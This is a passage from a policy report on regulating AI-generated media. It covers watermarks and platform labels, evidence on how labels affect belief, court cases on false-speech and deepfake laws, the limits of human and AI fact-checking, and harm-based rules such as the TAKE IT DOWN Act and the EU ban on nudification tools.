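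Open-weight models make this gap hard to close. Marking is often a separate step after generation, so whoever downloads the model can leave it out. Developers could build the watermark into the model to make it harder to remove, but that would not affect the copies people already have. From January 2027, California will prohibit sites that host generative AI systems from knowingly offering systems that do not add the required marks. This could make unmarked tools harder for casual users to find, but it will not stop a propagandist from running an old model on his own computer.

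Marks are more common in files from the best-known products. Rijsbosch and colleagues generated 17 files with ten popular tools in September 2026, and 15 of them carried machine-readable marks. A producer who uses one of these tools and doesn't try to remove the mark will probably end up with a marked file, though uploading it may remove the mark.

### What platforms label

Indicator posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. It reported in October 2025 that the platforms had correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33 percent. Pinterest did best, at 55 percent, while Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

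Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 percent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 and was the only platform not to improve. Results depended heavily on the generator, and IPTC notes that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models.

In the September test, Rijsbosch and colleagues made 59 uploads, and the platforms labelled 36 (61 percent). Instagram labelled 14 of 17, YouTube five of eight, TikTok ten of 17 and X seven of 17. YouTube did not label the one OpenAI video it was tested on. Instagram seems to have improved a lot since March, but the two tests used different generators and the later one was small.

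All these tests used files whose marks nobody had tried to remove, so they are weak evidence about people who want to deceive. Rijsbosch and colleagues studied real posts, collecting 10,722 in late August 2026 and annotating 500 by hand. Among those they had found by searching for subjects such as war and floods, they identified 43 deepfakes. The platforms had labelled 14 of these (33 percent), but with so few posts the true rate could plausibly be from 20 to 48 percent. The annotators may also have missed the most convincing deepfakes. The deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views.

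A label also has to be visible. Viewers could see only 60 percent of Instagram's labels and 82 percent of YouTube's without opening the post's description. Few people look for more information even when they see a label. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content*, Instagram displayed AI labels more than a trillion times over 29 days in October 2024, and users clicked on them or took some other action about 60 million times, or about once every 17,000 displays. Viewers can understand a label without clicking on it, but these figures don't show that many did.

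### Meta's rule for unlabelled posts

On 2 December 2026, Meta announced that Instagram and Facebook would limit the reach of realistic AI-generated content that its creator has not labelled. Meta's earlier rule required labels on realistic video and audio but not on images. The new rule covers all three if people could reasonably mistake them for authentic recordings, according to *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels* (Sunnetci, 2026). It exempts cartoons, other obviously stylised material and content with only minor AI edits.

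Meta leaves the unlabeled post up but stops recommending it and notifies the creator. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* that the creator can make the post eligible again by adding a label, or can ask for a review. *Facebook expands AI disclosures* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that creators who repeatedly fail to label their posts face restrictions on their whole profile or page. Facebook pages that regularly feature an AI-generated person must also carry an "AI-generated Page" label or lose reach. MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label* describes a similar rule for profiles that Instagram had already introduced at the end of August.

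The sanction is mild and easy to reverse, which suits a rule that relies on imperfect detection. But it leaves a photographer whose real picture Meta has misclassified with an odd choice between waiting for a review and recovering her reach by falsely declaring that AI made the picture. Meta made a related mistake in 2024, when its "Made with AI" label surprised many creators by appearing on content with only minor AI edits, according to Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*. Meta then changed the wording to "AI info".

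Whether creators benefit from labelling their videos depends on how often Meta catches those who don't. Suppose a realistic AI video gets 100,000 views without a label and 90,000 with one. If Meta catches an unlabelled video, the creator adds the label after a day out of the recommendations and ends up with 80,000 views. If Meta catches a third of such videos, leaving off the label brings about 93,000 views on average, more than the 90,000 from labelling. Labelling brings more views only if Meta catches more than half. These figures are illustrative, and the threat to the whole profile should make hiding a video's origin less attractive for anyone with a large following.

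Meta acknowledges that its systems can't identify every AI-generated post. Instagram now warns creators before they publish a file that contains AI signals. The warning helps people who forgot to add a label, but someone trying to avoid a label also learns from it that the file still carries a mark.

### What labels do to belief

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling headlines "AI-generated" made them seem less accurate and made people less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. Participants took "AI-generated" to mean that AI had written everything without human supervision, not that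 the headline was untrue.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment in which 3,861 British adults read an article about a proposed public policy. Half saw a label saying that AI had generated it. Those who saw the label rated the article as less accurate and were less interested in the policy, but were no less likely to support it. The participants were a random sample rather than volunteers, who are often used in online experiments but may not be typical.

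Labels may do little to make propaganda less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no author. The messages moved opinion by 9.7 percentage points on average, and the AI label made no significant difference, although almost 95 percent of the participants who were given an author believed what they were told. The AI label also did not change how accurate the message seemed, perhaps because it called the AI an expert.

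People can reasonably be persuaded by an argument labelled as AI-generated, since a good argument is equally good whoever wrote it. A video's value as evidence, however, depends on its being real. In three experiments with 673 participants, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a deepfake of somebody confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Most of those warned that the video was fake still relied on it when judging the person's guilt, including some who believed the warning. They may partly have been doing what they thought the task required, but the result casts doubt on labels as a remedy for deepfakes.

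Labels can also make unlabelled items seem more credible. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) tested this with fact-checking warnings in *The Implied Truth Effect*. When no headline carried a warning, people considered sharing 30 percent of the false ones. When some headlines did, people considered sharing 16 percent of the false headlines with a warning and 36 percent of those without.

AI labels seem to have a similar side effect. Höltervennhoff and colleagues studied how they affected more than 1,300 people in the United States and the EU. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reports that in their study, the labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with AI-generated images, but also made participants more receptive to false claims with human-made images and more sceptical of true claims with labelled AI images. If platforms miss most deepfakes on sensitive subjects, as the audit suggests,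 their labels may make the missed ones slightly more convincing.

A label can warn that content is misleading instead of saying that AI generated it. Wittenberg and colleagues compared the two kinds of label in experiments with more than 7,500 Americans, using misleading AI-generated images. Both kinds reduced belief in the claims. Labels that mentioned only AI did little to change whether people said they would engage with the post, but warnings about misleading content, with or without an AI label, were better at discouraging people from spreading it. Such warnings take much more work to apply, because somebody has to check the claim.

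### The cost of honest disclosure

A charity might use a generated picture of a child to protect a real child's privacy. If it labels the picture, some donors will trust the appeal less. A fraudster can generate a similar picture for a fake charity, avoid or remove the mark, and keep donors' trust. The labeling requirement, like the "ADV:" label on email, mainly burdens those who obey it.

It is uncertain how much labels reduce engagement. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which engagement fell for labelled content, while *Unspectacular Feed* describes another in which labels made no significant difference. Meta promises that adding a label will not itself reduce a post's reach. But if people spend less time on labelled posts, a ranking system that learns from viewing time will probably show those posts to fewer people anyway.

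Labels may do less damage to publishers if they explain why or how AI was used. In a study by Li and Lu, readers responded more favourably to generated news images when the publisher said they protected someone's privacy than when it said they saved money. The images still lowered trust in the organisation compared with photographs. Altay and Gilardi's result suggests that a newspaper could also benefit from saying that an editor had checked an AI-written article. But more detailed labels give dishonest publishers more to lie about, and a platform can verify a mark much more easily than it can verify that an editor checked an article.

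### The value of marks that readers ignore

Marks may still be worthwhile even if readers ignore labels, because platforms and investigators can use them. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helped develop C2PA, told Indicator that some platforms read the data for internal purposes without showing it to users. A platform can use marks to count AI-generated uploads, filter them for people who don't want them, or enforce a rule like Meta's.

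Investigators can also use evidence that would confuse the public. Young and colleagues recommend giving investigators access to weak signals, such as a possible fingerprint match, which they can check against other evidence. If the video of the Indian finance minister had carried a surviving watermark, the police might have learned which company's system generated it and asked that company for account records. But this works only if the fraudsters used a system that adds marks, which careful fraudsters would avoid.

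People have more reason to preserve a mark when it certifies real footage. A news agency that signs its photographs wants the signature to survive so that it can answer a politician who dismisses a genuine picture as AI-generated. But if viewers start to distrust everything unsigned, they could also disbelieve people without suitable cameras, such as somebody filming police violence on an old phone.

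Real footage can also acquire a misleading AI label. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who makes a trivial AI edit to an authentic photograph. The new manifest accurately records that AI altered part of the image, but a platform that reduces this to an "AI" label makes the whole scene look fake. Young and colleagues recommend showing viewers which part of the picture changed and, where possible, the original. That would help a careful fact-checker more than someone scrolling through a feed.

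### Compulsory labels and American free speech

In the United States, the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it. But in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require factual, uncontroversial disclosures in advertisements if they are reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. A short AI label on an advertisement would probably pass this test.

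Political speech and satire are harder to regulate. In October 2024, a federal judge in *Kohls v. Bonta* blocked most of a California law on deceptive election content. The law required parodies to carry a label in text at least as large as the largest other text in the video. The label would have filled the whole screen in Christopher Kohls's parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement.

The judge objected to the label's size, so smaller labels may still be allowed. A hidden mark that records only that AI made the content is probably easier to defend, because it doesn't change the visible message. If the mark had to identify the speaker, it would threaten anonymous political speech, much as Virginia's ban on false email headers did.

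## Rules that turn on accuracy

An accuracy rule applies to the claim, whoever or whatever presents it, so somebody has to check whether the claim is true. Viewers cannot tell whether a video is true just from knowing that AI made it, since a generated presenter can read out the correct train times and a human actor can lie.

### What somebody has to prove

The enforcer first has to identify a factual claim, such as "the bridge closed on Tuesday", rather than an opinion, such as "the council is useless", and then show that the claim was false. Many rules also require proof that the speaker knew it was false (intent) and that the falsehood could affect someone's decisions (materiality). These conditions protect people who make honest or trivial mistakes, but they also give liars more grounds to contest a case.

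Suppose a video says that a vitamin pill cured the narrator's cousin of cancer. The claim could be false because the cousin doesn't exist, is still ill, or recovered because of surgery. An enforcer would need different evidence in each case, and might need medical records. The video of India's finance minister promoting a trading platform was much easier to judge, because the government could say that she had never endorsed it.

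### Advertisements and fake reviews

Accuracy rules work best when they cover a narrow subject. Under American law on deceptive advertising, the FTC has to show that a claim is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice, but it does not have to prove that the advertiser meant to deceive. Advertisers must also have evidence for factual claims before publishing them, so the FTC can ask the vitamin company for its trials instead of running its own.

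The FTC's 2024 rule on fake reviews is narrower still. It prohibits businesses from writing or selling reviews attributed to people who do not exist or who never used the product, and from buying reviews that they knew or should have known were fake. Courts can impose penalties of more than $50,000 per violation on businesses that knowingly break the rule. It applies to fake reviews whether a person or an AI wrote them.

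The FTC only needs to show that a reviewer never used a vacuum cleaner, not whether the vacuum cleaner is any good. Payment records or an order for 500 reviews may be enough. If a seller gave real customers a language model to write their reviews with, the reviews would be more alike, but they would not be false or break the rule as long as they described what those customers experienced.

### Laws that cover any subject

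Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act, or POFMA, took effect in 2019 and covers false statements of fact on any subject. A government minister who considers it in the public interest can order someone to publish a correction or take a statement down. The minister can order a correction even if the speaker had good reason to believe the statement was true. A speaker who disagrees must first ask the minister to withdraw the order, and can go to the High Court only if the minister refuses.

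POFMA also has criminal penalties, but they apply only if the speaker knew or had reason to believe that the statement was false and that it was likely to cause one of several listed harms, such as a loss of public confidence in the government.

The British offence of false communications, which took effect in January 2024, also applies to any subject but has a much stricter test. Prosecutors must prove that the sender knew the information was false and intended it to cause non-trivial psychological or physical harm to a likely audience. The sender must also have had no reasonable excuse. Recognised news publishers are exempt. In August 2024, a court jailed a man for three months for pretending in a TikTok livestream that rioters were chasing him through Derby.

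Someone who shares a false rumour about a poisoned reservoir because they believe it commits no offence under the British law, but a minister can use Singapore's POFMA to make them publish a correction. The correction may reach people who would otherwise stop drinking safe water. POFMA is therefore better suited to stopping a rumour quickly, but it lets a politician, who may be the subject of the statement, make the first decision about what is true.

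### The lie about a medal

In 2007, Xavier Alvarez falsely told a meeting of a Californian water board that he held the Medal of Honor, the highest American award for valour. A federal law, the Stolen Valor Act, made this lie a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. Nobody disputed that the claim was false or that he knew it, so the case tested whether the government could punish someone just for lying.

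In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the Act was unconstitutional, but the six disagreed on the reasons. Justice Kennedy wrote for four of them that the First Amendment has no general exception for false statements, according to FindLaw's text of the opinion. Fraud and defamation laws are valid because they deal with falsehoods that cause a legally recognised harm, and perjury laws because lies in court threaten the integrity of judgments. Kennedy worried that if the government could punish Alvarez's lie, it could make lying a crime on an endless list of other subjects.

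Justices Breyer and Kagan applied a less demanding test. They accepted that the government often has good reason to prohibit false statements, but thought this law was too broad. A law that required proof of specific harm, or that focused on lies more likely to cause it, might have satisfied them. Hudson's *United States v. Alvarez (2012)* notes that the three dissenters would have upheld the Act because they thought the Constitution does not protect false factual statements that do real harm and serve no legitimate interest.

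In 2013, Congress passed a new version that covers only people who lie about their military record to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit. Alvarez seems to have lied only to impress people, so the new law would probably not have applied to him.

### California's election deepfakes

California passed two laws on election deepfakes in September 2024, after Christopher Kohls published a parody of Kamala Harris. One, AB 2839, covered digitally altered audio, images and video that would falsely appear authentic to a reasonable person and were "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's reputation or chances. Anyone who received such material could sue whoever distributed it. The other, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label similar content.

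Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked most of AB 2839 in October 2024 and struck down the whole law on 29 August 2025 in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). He accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections, and cited calls that imitated President Biden's voice and told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the 2024 primary. But he held that the state had not used the least restrictive means of protecting elections.

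His main objection was that the law didn't require anyone to have been harmed. Defamation law compensates people whose reputations have suffered, and fraud requires a victim who relied on the lie, but AB 2839 applied as soon as harm was reasonably likely. Since any recipient could sue, political opponents could also have used the law to harass each other. The law was also one-sided, because it penalised a deepfake that made a candidate look corrupt but not one that made her look heroic.

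Mendez suggested several narrower laws. California could prohibit false statements about the time, place or manner of voting, which officials can check against a published schedule. It could target falsehoods that actually intimidate voters or interfere with voting, or allow only harmed candidates to sue. The first would still be an accuracy rule, but on a subject where the truth is rarely in doubt.

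California argued that parody was safe because it did not pretend to be authentic, but the state had earlier conceded that a voter might have thought the Harris video was real. Mendez, who had already objected to the size of the label on parodies, wrote that a compulsory disclaimer would "kill the joke".

Mendez struck down AB 2655 for a different reason, ruling on 20 August 2025 that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. California appealed, and in January 2026 it asked the appeals court to reinstate the law, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. The challengers responded in March with Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026). It lists only issues concerning AB 2655, so the ruling against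 AB 2839 seems likely to stand. The case timeline in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), by Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, shows no decision on the appeal.

### Hawaii and Minnesota

A federal judge in Hawaii reached a conclusion similar to Mendez's in January 2026. Hawaii's law banned distributing deceptive AI-made election advertisements without a disclaimer in reckless disregard of the risk of harming a candidate or changing how people voted. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026), the judge called this risk speculative and found the law too vague. Speakers would have had to guess how dangerous an official might consider a joke, and officials could have judged their opponents' jokes to be more dangerous.

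Minnesota's law is still in force. According to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*, the law makes it a crime to share a deepfake within 90 days of an election or party convention, but only if the person knows it is a deepfake and intends to harm a candidate's reputation or influence the election. A judge there rejected the argument that Section 230 overrides the law but did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment.

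In February 2026, an appeals court also refused to suspend the Minnesota law during a separate lawsuit. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the legislator who asked for the suspension had waited 16 months to do so. The law's survival so far is therefore weak evidence that a ban on election deepfakes is constitutional if it requires knowledge and intent.

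### How platforms judged truth

The First Amendment does not stop a private platform from removing lies. From 2016, Meta paid independent organisations to check posts on Facebook and later Instagram. If they rated a post false, Meta labelled it and showed it to fewer people. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end this programme in the United States, saying the fact-checkers had been too politically biased. The US programme ended that April.

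Meta replaced the fact-checkers with a version of Community Notes, which X already used. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. A note appears publicly only if raters who have usually disagreed with each other find it helpful. This makes it hard for one political side to control the notes, but a false claim may not get a note if the two sides can't agree that it is false. Meta also dropped the penalty, so a note doesn't automatically reduce a post's reach.

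More than 90 percent of the 1.76 million notes that people wrote on X from January 2021 to March 2025 did not reach the public, according to the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group. Those that did took an average of 14 days to appear in 2025, down from more than 100 in 2022. In September 2025, Meta reported that users had written 15,000 notes on its platforms and that 6 percent, about 900, had appeared. Some of the unpublished notes were presumably wrong or unnecessary, so these percentages don't measure how many false posts went uncorrected.

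Notes seem to reduce sharing once people can see them. Slaughter and colleagues (2025) found that reposts fell by 46 percent after a note appeared on an X post. But if three-quarters of the reposts happen before the note appears, it prevents fewer than 12 percent of the total. A note that arrives after two weeks will prevent almost none, because few posts are still spreading by then.

YouTube has mostly reduced the range of subjects on which it judges whether claims are true. After the 2020 US presidential election, it began removing claims that widespread fraud had changed the result, and it later did the same for elections in Germany and Brazil. Since 31 January 2025, the rule has covered only three Brazilian presidential elections, according to YouTube's record of policy changes. In March 2025, YouTube also merged its COVID-19 rules into its general policy on medical misinformation.

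Some accuracy rules have become stricter. In October 2025, YouTube began removing videos that falsely claim tobacco or nicotine is harmless or not addictive. It also tightened enforcement against titles and thumbnails that promise something the video does not deliver, starting in India. The rule on titles and thumbnails is unusually easy to enforce because a reviewer can compare them with the video without needing outside evidence. It would cover a video titled "Minister resigns" that reports no resignation, but not one whose narrator falsely says the minister resigned.

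### The number of reviewers

A platform that wanted to check facts more widely would need thousands of reviewers. If 1 percent of the 20 million videos uploaded to YouTube each day contained a claim worth checking, and each check took ten minutes, the 200,000 checks would take about 33,000 hours a day. That would require some 4,200 reviewers on eight-hour shifts, or perhaps 7,000 employees after allowing for weekends and holidays.

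At $25 an hour, the reviewers would cost about $300 million a year. YouTube earned more than $36 billion from advertising in 2024, so the cost alone does not rule out hiring them. The assumption that each check takes ten minutes matters more. Ten minutes may be enough to confirm that a minister did not resign, but not to investigate a claim about vaccine deaths. If the average check took two hours, YouTube would need 50,000 reviewers on duty every day.

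The calculation also assumes somebody has already picked the right 200,000 videos. If YouTube waited to see which videos became popular, many people would have seen the false ones by then.

### Can AI do the checking?

AI systems can read a transcript, search for evidence and write an assessment in seconds, so they could in principle check every upload. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, the plaintiffs' expert named Grok, the chatbot built into X, alongside Community Notes as a scalable alternative to California's law. X has also let automated systems propose notes since 2025, although human volunteers still decide which appear. Writing notes faster helps little if most notes are waiting for volunteers to agree on them.

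The error rate determines whether AI could replace the human reviewers. Suppose an AI checker examines all 20 million videos, and 200,000 of them contain a serious falsehood. If it catches 95 percent of these and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others, it produces 190,000 correct flags and 990,000 wrong ones, so about five out of six flags are wrong. Checking every flag would take about 24,600 human reviewers, nearly six times as many as in the first calculation.

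With a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, only about 19,800 flags would be wrong, and nine out of ten would be correct. Some 4,400 reviewers could then check every flag, which would solve the platform's problem of finding the right videos. But a test in which half the claims are false can make a poor checker look good, because true claims, the ones it could flag by mistake, make up a much smaller share of the test than of a real platform.

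An average error rate also doesn't show which claims the checker gets wrong. A checker will probably do well on old claims that many reliable sources discuss, such as whether nicotine is addictive. It has much less evidence for checking a video about a dam that reportedly burst 20 minutes ago. It will flag eyewitness accounts if it treats a claim as false because no news outlet has reported it, but if it waits for confirmation, it will be late, as human fact-checkers are. Producers can also run their scripts through the same or a similar model and reword them until they pass.

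### The doctor who died after a vaccination

An accurate checker would still miss true stories that mislead people. *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) compares the effects of false stories about COVID-19 vaccines with those of stories that were discouraging but not false. It defines a story's impact as its effect on each viewer multiplied by the number of viewers.

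In experiments with 18,725 participants, researchers measured how headlines from 130 stories changed people's willingness to be vaccinated, then used the results to predict the effects of 13,206 vaccine links shared on Facebook from January to March 2021. According to CIDRAP's *Study*, an article from an American infectious-disease research centre, false claims about the vaccine lowered people's intention to get vaccinated by 1.5 percentage points. Links that fact-checkers had flagged did more damage per view than unflagged ones, which suggests that the fact-checkers chose their targets reasonably well.

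But few people saw the flagged links, which had 8.7 million views, or 0.3 percent of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine-related links. That is roughly one view for every 27 of Facebook's approximately 233 million users in the United States. A reduction of 1.5 points per view would therefore lower the average across users by only about 0.06 points. Allen and colleagues estimated that flagged links lowered the average by 0.05 points, while unflagged links that were sceptical of vaccines lowered it by 2.28 points, a 46-fold difference.

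One Chicago Tribune story had more than six times as many views as all the flagged links combined. It reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after a COVID vaccination and that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was investigating why. The headline was accurate, but it did not say how rare such deaths were or whether the vaccine had caused this one.

The size of the difference is less certain than its direction. Allen and colleagues measured what people in an experiment said they intended to do after seeing headlines, then extrapolated the results to Facebook. Some unflagged links may also have been false, since fact-checkers could not check everything. And Facebook showed flagged posts to fewer people, so the fact-checking programme may account for some of the 46-fold difference. Without it, the flagged links would probably have had more views, but they would have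 needed many times as many to match the effect of the unflagged ones.

The study was not about AI content, and the most widely seen story came from an established newspaper. But a producer could now use AI to make an accurate video about every reported death after a vaccination. Each video could pass a fact-check, yet together they could give regular viewers a badly wrong idea of the risk.

### Content that claims nothing, or nothing checkable

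Much mass-produced content makes no claims about the world that anyone could fact-check. Examples include an AI-generated monkey stealing a banana, ten hours of generated rain sounds and a counting song about ducks. An accuracy rule would leave nearly all of this alone, whatever its volume, and would not help a musician whose royalties shrink because of fake plays.

Producers can try to avoid an accuracy rule by presenting false claims as fiction, opinions or questions. A channel might generate 300 stories in which a real senator storms out of a hearing, and describe them as fiction in small print under each video. A rule can address this by using the standard of what an ordinary viewer would believe, as defamation law often does, but then somebody has to judge each video in context. The producer can also rewrite the claim as an opinion ("I think she is hiding something") or a question ("Did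 she take the money?"). A language model can convert a whole script this way in seconds.

Selective truth is harder to regulate. POFMA counts a statement as false if it is misleading in the context in which it appears, so it might cover the videos about deaths after vaccination. This wider definition reaches misleading content that a ban on false statements alone would miss, but it could also cover the Chicago Tribune's article, which reported a death that public-health officials were investigating. If newspapers had to prove that each true story left a balanced impression, they would probably publish fewer stories about vaccine safety, including any that exposed a genuine problem.

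YouTube's rule on AI "experts" avoids this difficulty because it applies even when the advice is correct. A platform can also avoid deciding which videos are misleading by requiring more context on a few subjects, such as a link to vaccination statistics under every video about vaccine deaths.

### Satire, contested science and dissent

A rule's accuracy also depends on which source it treats as correct. In October 2020, YouTube prohibited claims about COVID-19 vaccines that contradicted the expert consensus of local health authorities or the World Health Organization (WHO). Reviewers could then check claims against official guidance instead of assessing the research themselves, but they would also repeat any mistakes in that guidance. In March 2020, the WHO had told the public that COVID-19 was not airborne, and it later accepted that the virus does spread through the air. A rule based on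 its March advice would have classified researchers' correct claims about airborne spread as misinformation.

Facebook made a similar decision about the origin of the virus. In February 2021, it began removing claims that the virus was man-made. It stopped in May 2021, as governments and scientists took the possibility of a laboratory origin more seriously. The virus's origin was still unsettled, and Facebook had removed one side of the debate for three months.

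Platforms can limit the damage from mistaken accuracy judgments by using milder sanctions when the evidence is weak. A note on a correct but unpopular paper leaves people free to read it and disagree with the note, whereas removal hides the argument that might have changed their minds. But removal also stops false content from misleading more people, which matters more when the content is dangerous, such as a video telling people to drink bleach.

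Satirists face a different problem, because they say false things on purpose and rely on the audience to notice. A parody that fools nobody is safe under most accuracy rules, but more parodies will fool someone as realistic voices and faces become easier to generate. The British offence would rarely apply to satirists, since they do not normally intend to harm the audience. Many of them would, however, break a rule whose only test is whether a viewer could have believed the video.

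Dissidents are most at risk when the government decides what is false. The first order under Singapore's POFMA, in November 2019, went to Brad Bowyer, an opposition party member, over a Facebook post that questioned the independence of state-linked investment companies. He added the government's correction and left his own post up, so readers could see both. That is much better than deletion, but the minister still chose which of many false or disputed statements to answer.

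## Rules that turn on demonstrated harm

The fraud and defamation laws that Justice Kennedy contrasted with Xavier Alvarez's lie about his medal are one kind of harm rule. A court can make someone pay for an injury afterwards. A legislature can ban a category of content because it nearly always hurts someone, and a regulator can make companies reduce a risk before anyone has proved an injury. Only the court case requires proof that a particular person suffered.

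### Liability after an injury

In most English-speaking countries, a victim suing for fraud must prove that the defendant made a false statement knowingly or recklessly, meant the victim to rely on it, and so caused a loss. The man in Kozhikode could prove his loss from his bank transfers, but somebody would first have to find the fraudsters, who may be abroad and may have spent the money.

Claims for defamation or impersonation require an identifiable victim. Two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, sued the AI company Lovo for selling what they said were clones of their voices. They brought claims under New York civil-rights and consumer-protection laws, federal trademark and copyright law, and contract and fraud law. In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc*, Oetken (2025) dismissed the trademark claims but let those about contract, likeness and consumer deception continue. The ruling came more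 than a year after the actors sued and decided only which claims could proceed.

Victims who can't reach a fraudster sometimes sue the platform instead. In the United States, Section 230 usually defeats such claims. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) describes a possible exception in *Bouck*, where a judge let claims proceed on the theory that a platform's own generative AI tools can make it a "creator" of unlawful content. The judge had not yet examined any evidence, and other courts don't have to follow the ruling. Newsroom America reported in September 2026 that the FTC is also considering whether its rule against impersonating governments and businesses should deal with advertising systems that help such scams spread.

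### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

A lawsuit is a poor remedy for someone who mainly wants to get an intimate picture off the internet quickly. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became American law on 19 May 2025, therefore makes it a crime to post such a picture and requires platforms to remove it.

The criminal part took effect immediately. According to Free Speech Coalition's *Reminder* to the adult-entertainment industry, it covers real pictures and "digital forgeries". A forgery must look real to a reasonable person, and can be made with AI or ordinary editing software. If the picture shows an adult, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly published it without consent and either intended or caused harm. The maximum sentence is two years, or three if the picture shows a child. Someone who makes a forgery of an adult but neither publishes it nor threatens to does not commit the offence.

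The Take It Down Act's platform rules have applied since 19 May 2026. They cover websites and apps where users post content, including social media, messaging and gaming services, according to Digital Watch's *FTC guidance sets out platform duties under Take It Down Act*. Each platform must publish a clear explanation of how to request a removal. The person in the picture, or a representative, sends a signed request. Playboy's *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)* lists what else the request must contain: enough information to find the picture, a good-faith statement that its publication was not consensual, and contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the picture and any identical copies it knows of.

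A person requesting removal doesn't have to prove damage or that AI made the picture. Reed Smith's *Covered platforms, are you ready to Take It Down?* notes that the FTC can establish a violation with one complaint that shows a valid request and a picture that is still online. The penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) suggests that platforms number each request so that victims can track it.

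The duty to find copies is weak because an offender can generate a new picture instead of reposting the old one. If he posts ten different forgeries a day, the victim has to find and report ten a day, and each can stay up for 48 hours after she reports it. Deleting his account might help her more than deleting the pictures, but the Act does not require it.

The FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May. In September, its page *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) still included an invitation to submit complaints about missed deadlines. The agency does not appear to have announced a penalty against any platform, or published how many requests platforms have received and how many pictures they have removed. Without those numbers, it is hard to tell whether platforms are complying or the FTC is slow to act.

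### The European ban on nudification tools

The EU's new ban applies to the AI system rather than the picture. Around the start of 2026, people used X's chatbot, Grok, to undress strangers in photographs. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a campaign group's figure of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images. According to Techdirt, police have since arrested several people for making such material with Grok, in some cases after X reported them. The arrests required no new AI law because this material was already illegal.

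The European Commission's original proposal to amend the AI Act did not ban nudification apps. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the member states and the European Parliament each added a ban in 2026. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits supplying or using AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A provider breaks the rule if the system is intended to generate such material. A provider of a general-purpose image generator can also break it if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without major technical changes and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. Such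 safeguards might include refusing certain prompts, checking the output and acting on reports of misuse. A user breaks the rule only by using the system in order to make the prohibited material.

If somebody gets one nude picture past a generator's filters with a strange prompt that rarely works, the provider has probably not broken the law. The case against the provider is much stronger if the same prompt works every time and the provider ignores reports about it.

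The ban does not cover cartoons, unidentifiable people, or realistic pictures that leave intimate parts covered. Many of the Grok pictures put people in bikinis, so a tool that went no further than that with adults could comply with the new rule. The ban on use also does not cover private users, and neither does Article 50. A boy who uses an app to undress a photograph of an adult neighbour for his own amusement would not break the ban, though criminal law might still apply to him. The ban would apply to whoever supplied the app.

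Violations can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). But The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had warned a week earlier that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for enforcement. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that legislators rushed the ban and bypassed the AI Act's own procedure for reviewing its prohibitions.

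A rushed ban can also be too broad. Minnesota passed such a ban on nudification technology, and xAI, which makes Grok, sued in July 2026 to block it on free-speech grounds. Mike Masnick, who dislikes both Grok and its owner, argued in Techdirt that the law is so badly drafted that xAI is probably right. The European ban's long list of exceptions makes it harder to read but protects doctors, artists and clothes shops with virtual fitting rooms.

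### Duties to reduce a risk

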